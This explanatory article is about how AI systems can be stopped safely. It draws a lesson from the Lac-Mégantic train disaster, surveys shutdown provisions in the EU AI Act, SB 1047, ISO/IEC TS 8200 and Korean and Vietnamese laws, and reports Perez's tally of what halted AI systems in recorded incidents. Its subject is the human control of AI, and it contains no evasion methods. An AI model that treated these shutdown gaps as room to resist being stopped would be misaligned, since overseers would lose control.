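A rail accident in Canada shows why the definition of a safe state matters. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running engine. That night the engine caught fire, and firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down. The air pressure slowly fell, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

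The train had halted hours earlier and stayed still for a while even after the engine stopped, so someone who checked it soon after the firefighters finished could have thought it was safe. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train. A similar rule for AI systems would have to specify what a stopped system still depends on and how long it must remain safe unattended.

The effect of stopping an agent also depends on what someone cuts off. Cutting its access to a payment service prevents new payments but may leave a booking incomplete. Cutting the power can destroy records that a successor needs.

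The AI Act specifies who must inform whom in more detail than who must act. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its own use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Suppliers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. But nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped everywhere. A company that puts its own name on another's high-risk system takes over the supplier's legal duties, even if the original company still runs the model and is better able to stop it.

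SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further in some respects. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any training in progress, the model itself and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to take into account the risk that it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

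That caveat is sensible, but it doesn't require anyone to have a backup ready. If a power grid could not run without a dangerous model, the caveat could become a reason to keep the model running. It would be much more useful if combined with a duty to maintain backups.

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 standard on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers the process and cost of transferring control and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and like any general standard, it can't define a safe state for a particular task.

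### Rules and recorded stops

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. Of these, only the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation. The other four target the service or its use, for example by letting a regulator suspend it.

The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. It doesn't specify which agency should act, and the recipient of an order can refuse it for a good reason. Vietnam's law divides the responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can require them to suspend or recall it.

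None of the seven sets out the order in which to shut down an agent's different parts. They also include little about what to preserve, although a Chinese measure requires a company to keep records if it stops a service because of a major security threat. The company frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but no procedure for stopping a model that is already running.

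Perez acknowledges that his list of forty is probably incomplete. It also leaves out rules for activities that existed before AI, such as driving, where regulators have worked out some stopping procedures in detail. So the gap he found is in laws written specifically for AI.

In the incident part of his study, Perez started with 1,400 reports of harm and removed 187 in which AI played only a minor part. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified the incidents separately, using the same instructions and news reports. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had set in advance and decided the hardest cases himself.

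In the 241 incidents where something did stop the system, the cause was usually an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off in the system | 32 |

Agencies and courts account for about two-fifths of the stops. It is therefore not unusual for an order like the one in June to stop an AI system, though that order was unusual in its speed and scale.

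The two models' answers matched for about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but for only about 60 percent on whether a stop would have been possible. Matching answers can also be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious cases, and changed the answers for five.

The finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents is partly due to the database, which collects harms and near misses and so is unlikely to include a stop that quietly prevented any harm. Perez also didn't count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. His finding that the missing element was usually legal authority depends partly on his choice to classify harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal failure. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would classify many of these cases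 as technical.

The three questions did not cover whether a stop left things in a safe state, so a dangerous stop counts the same as a safe one.
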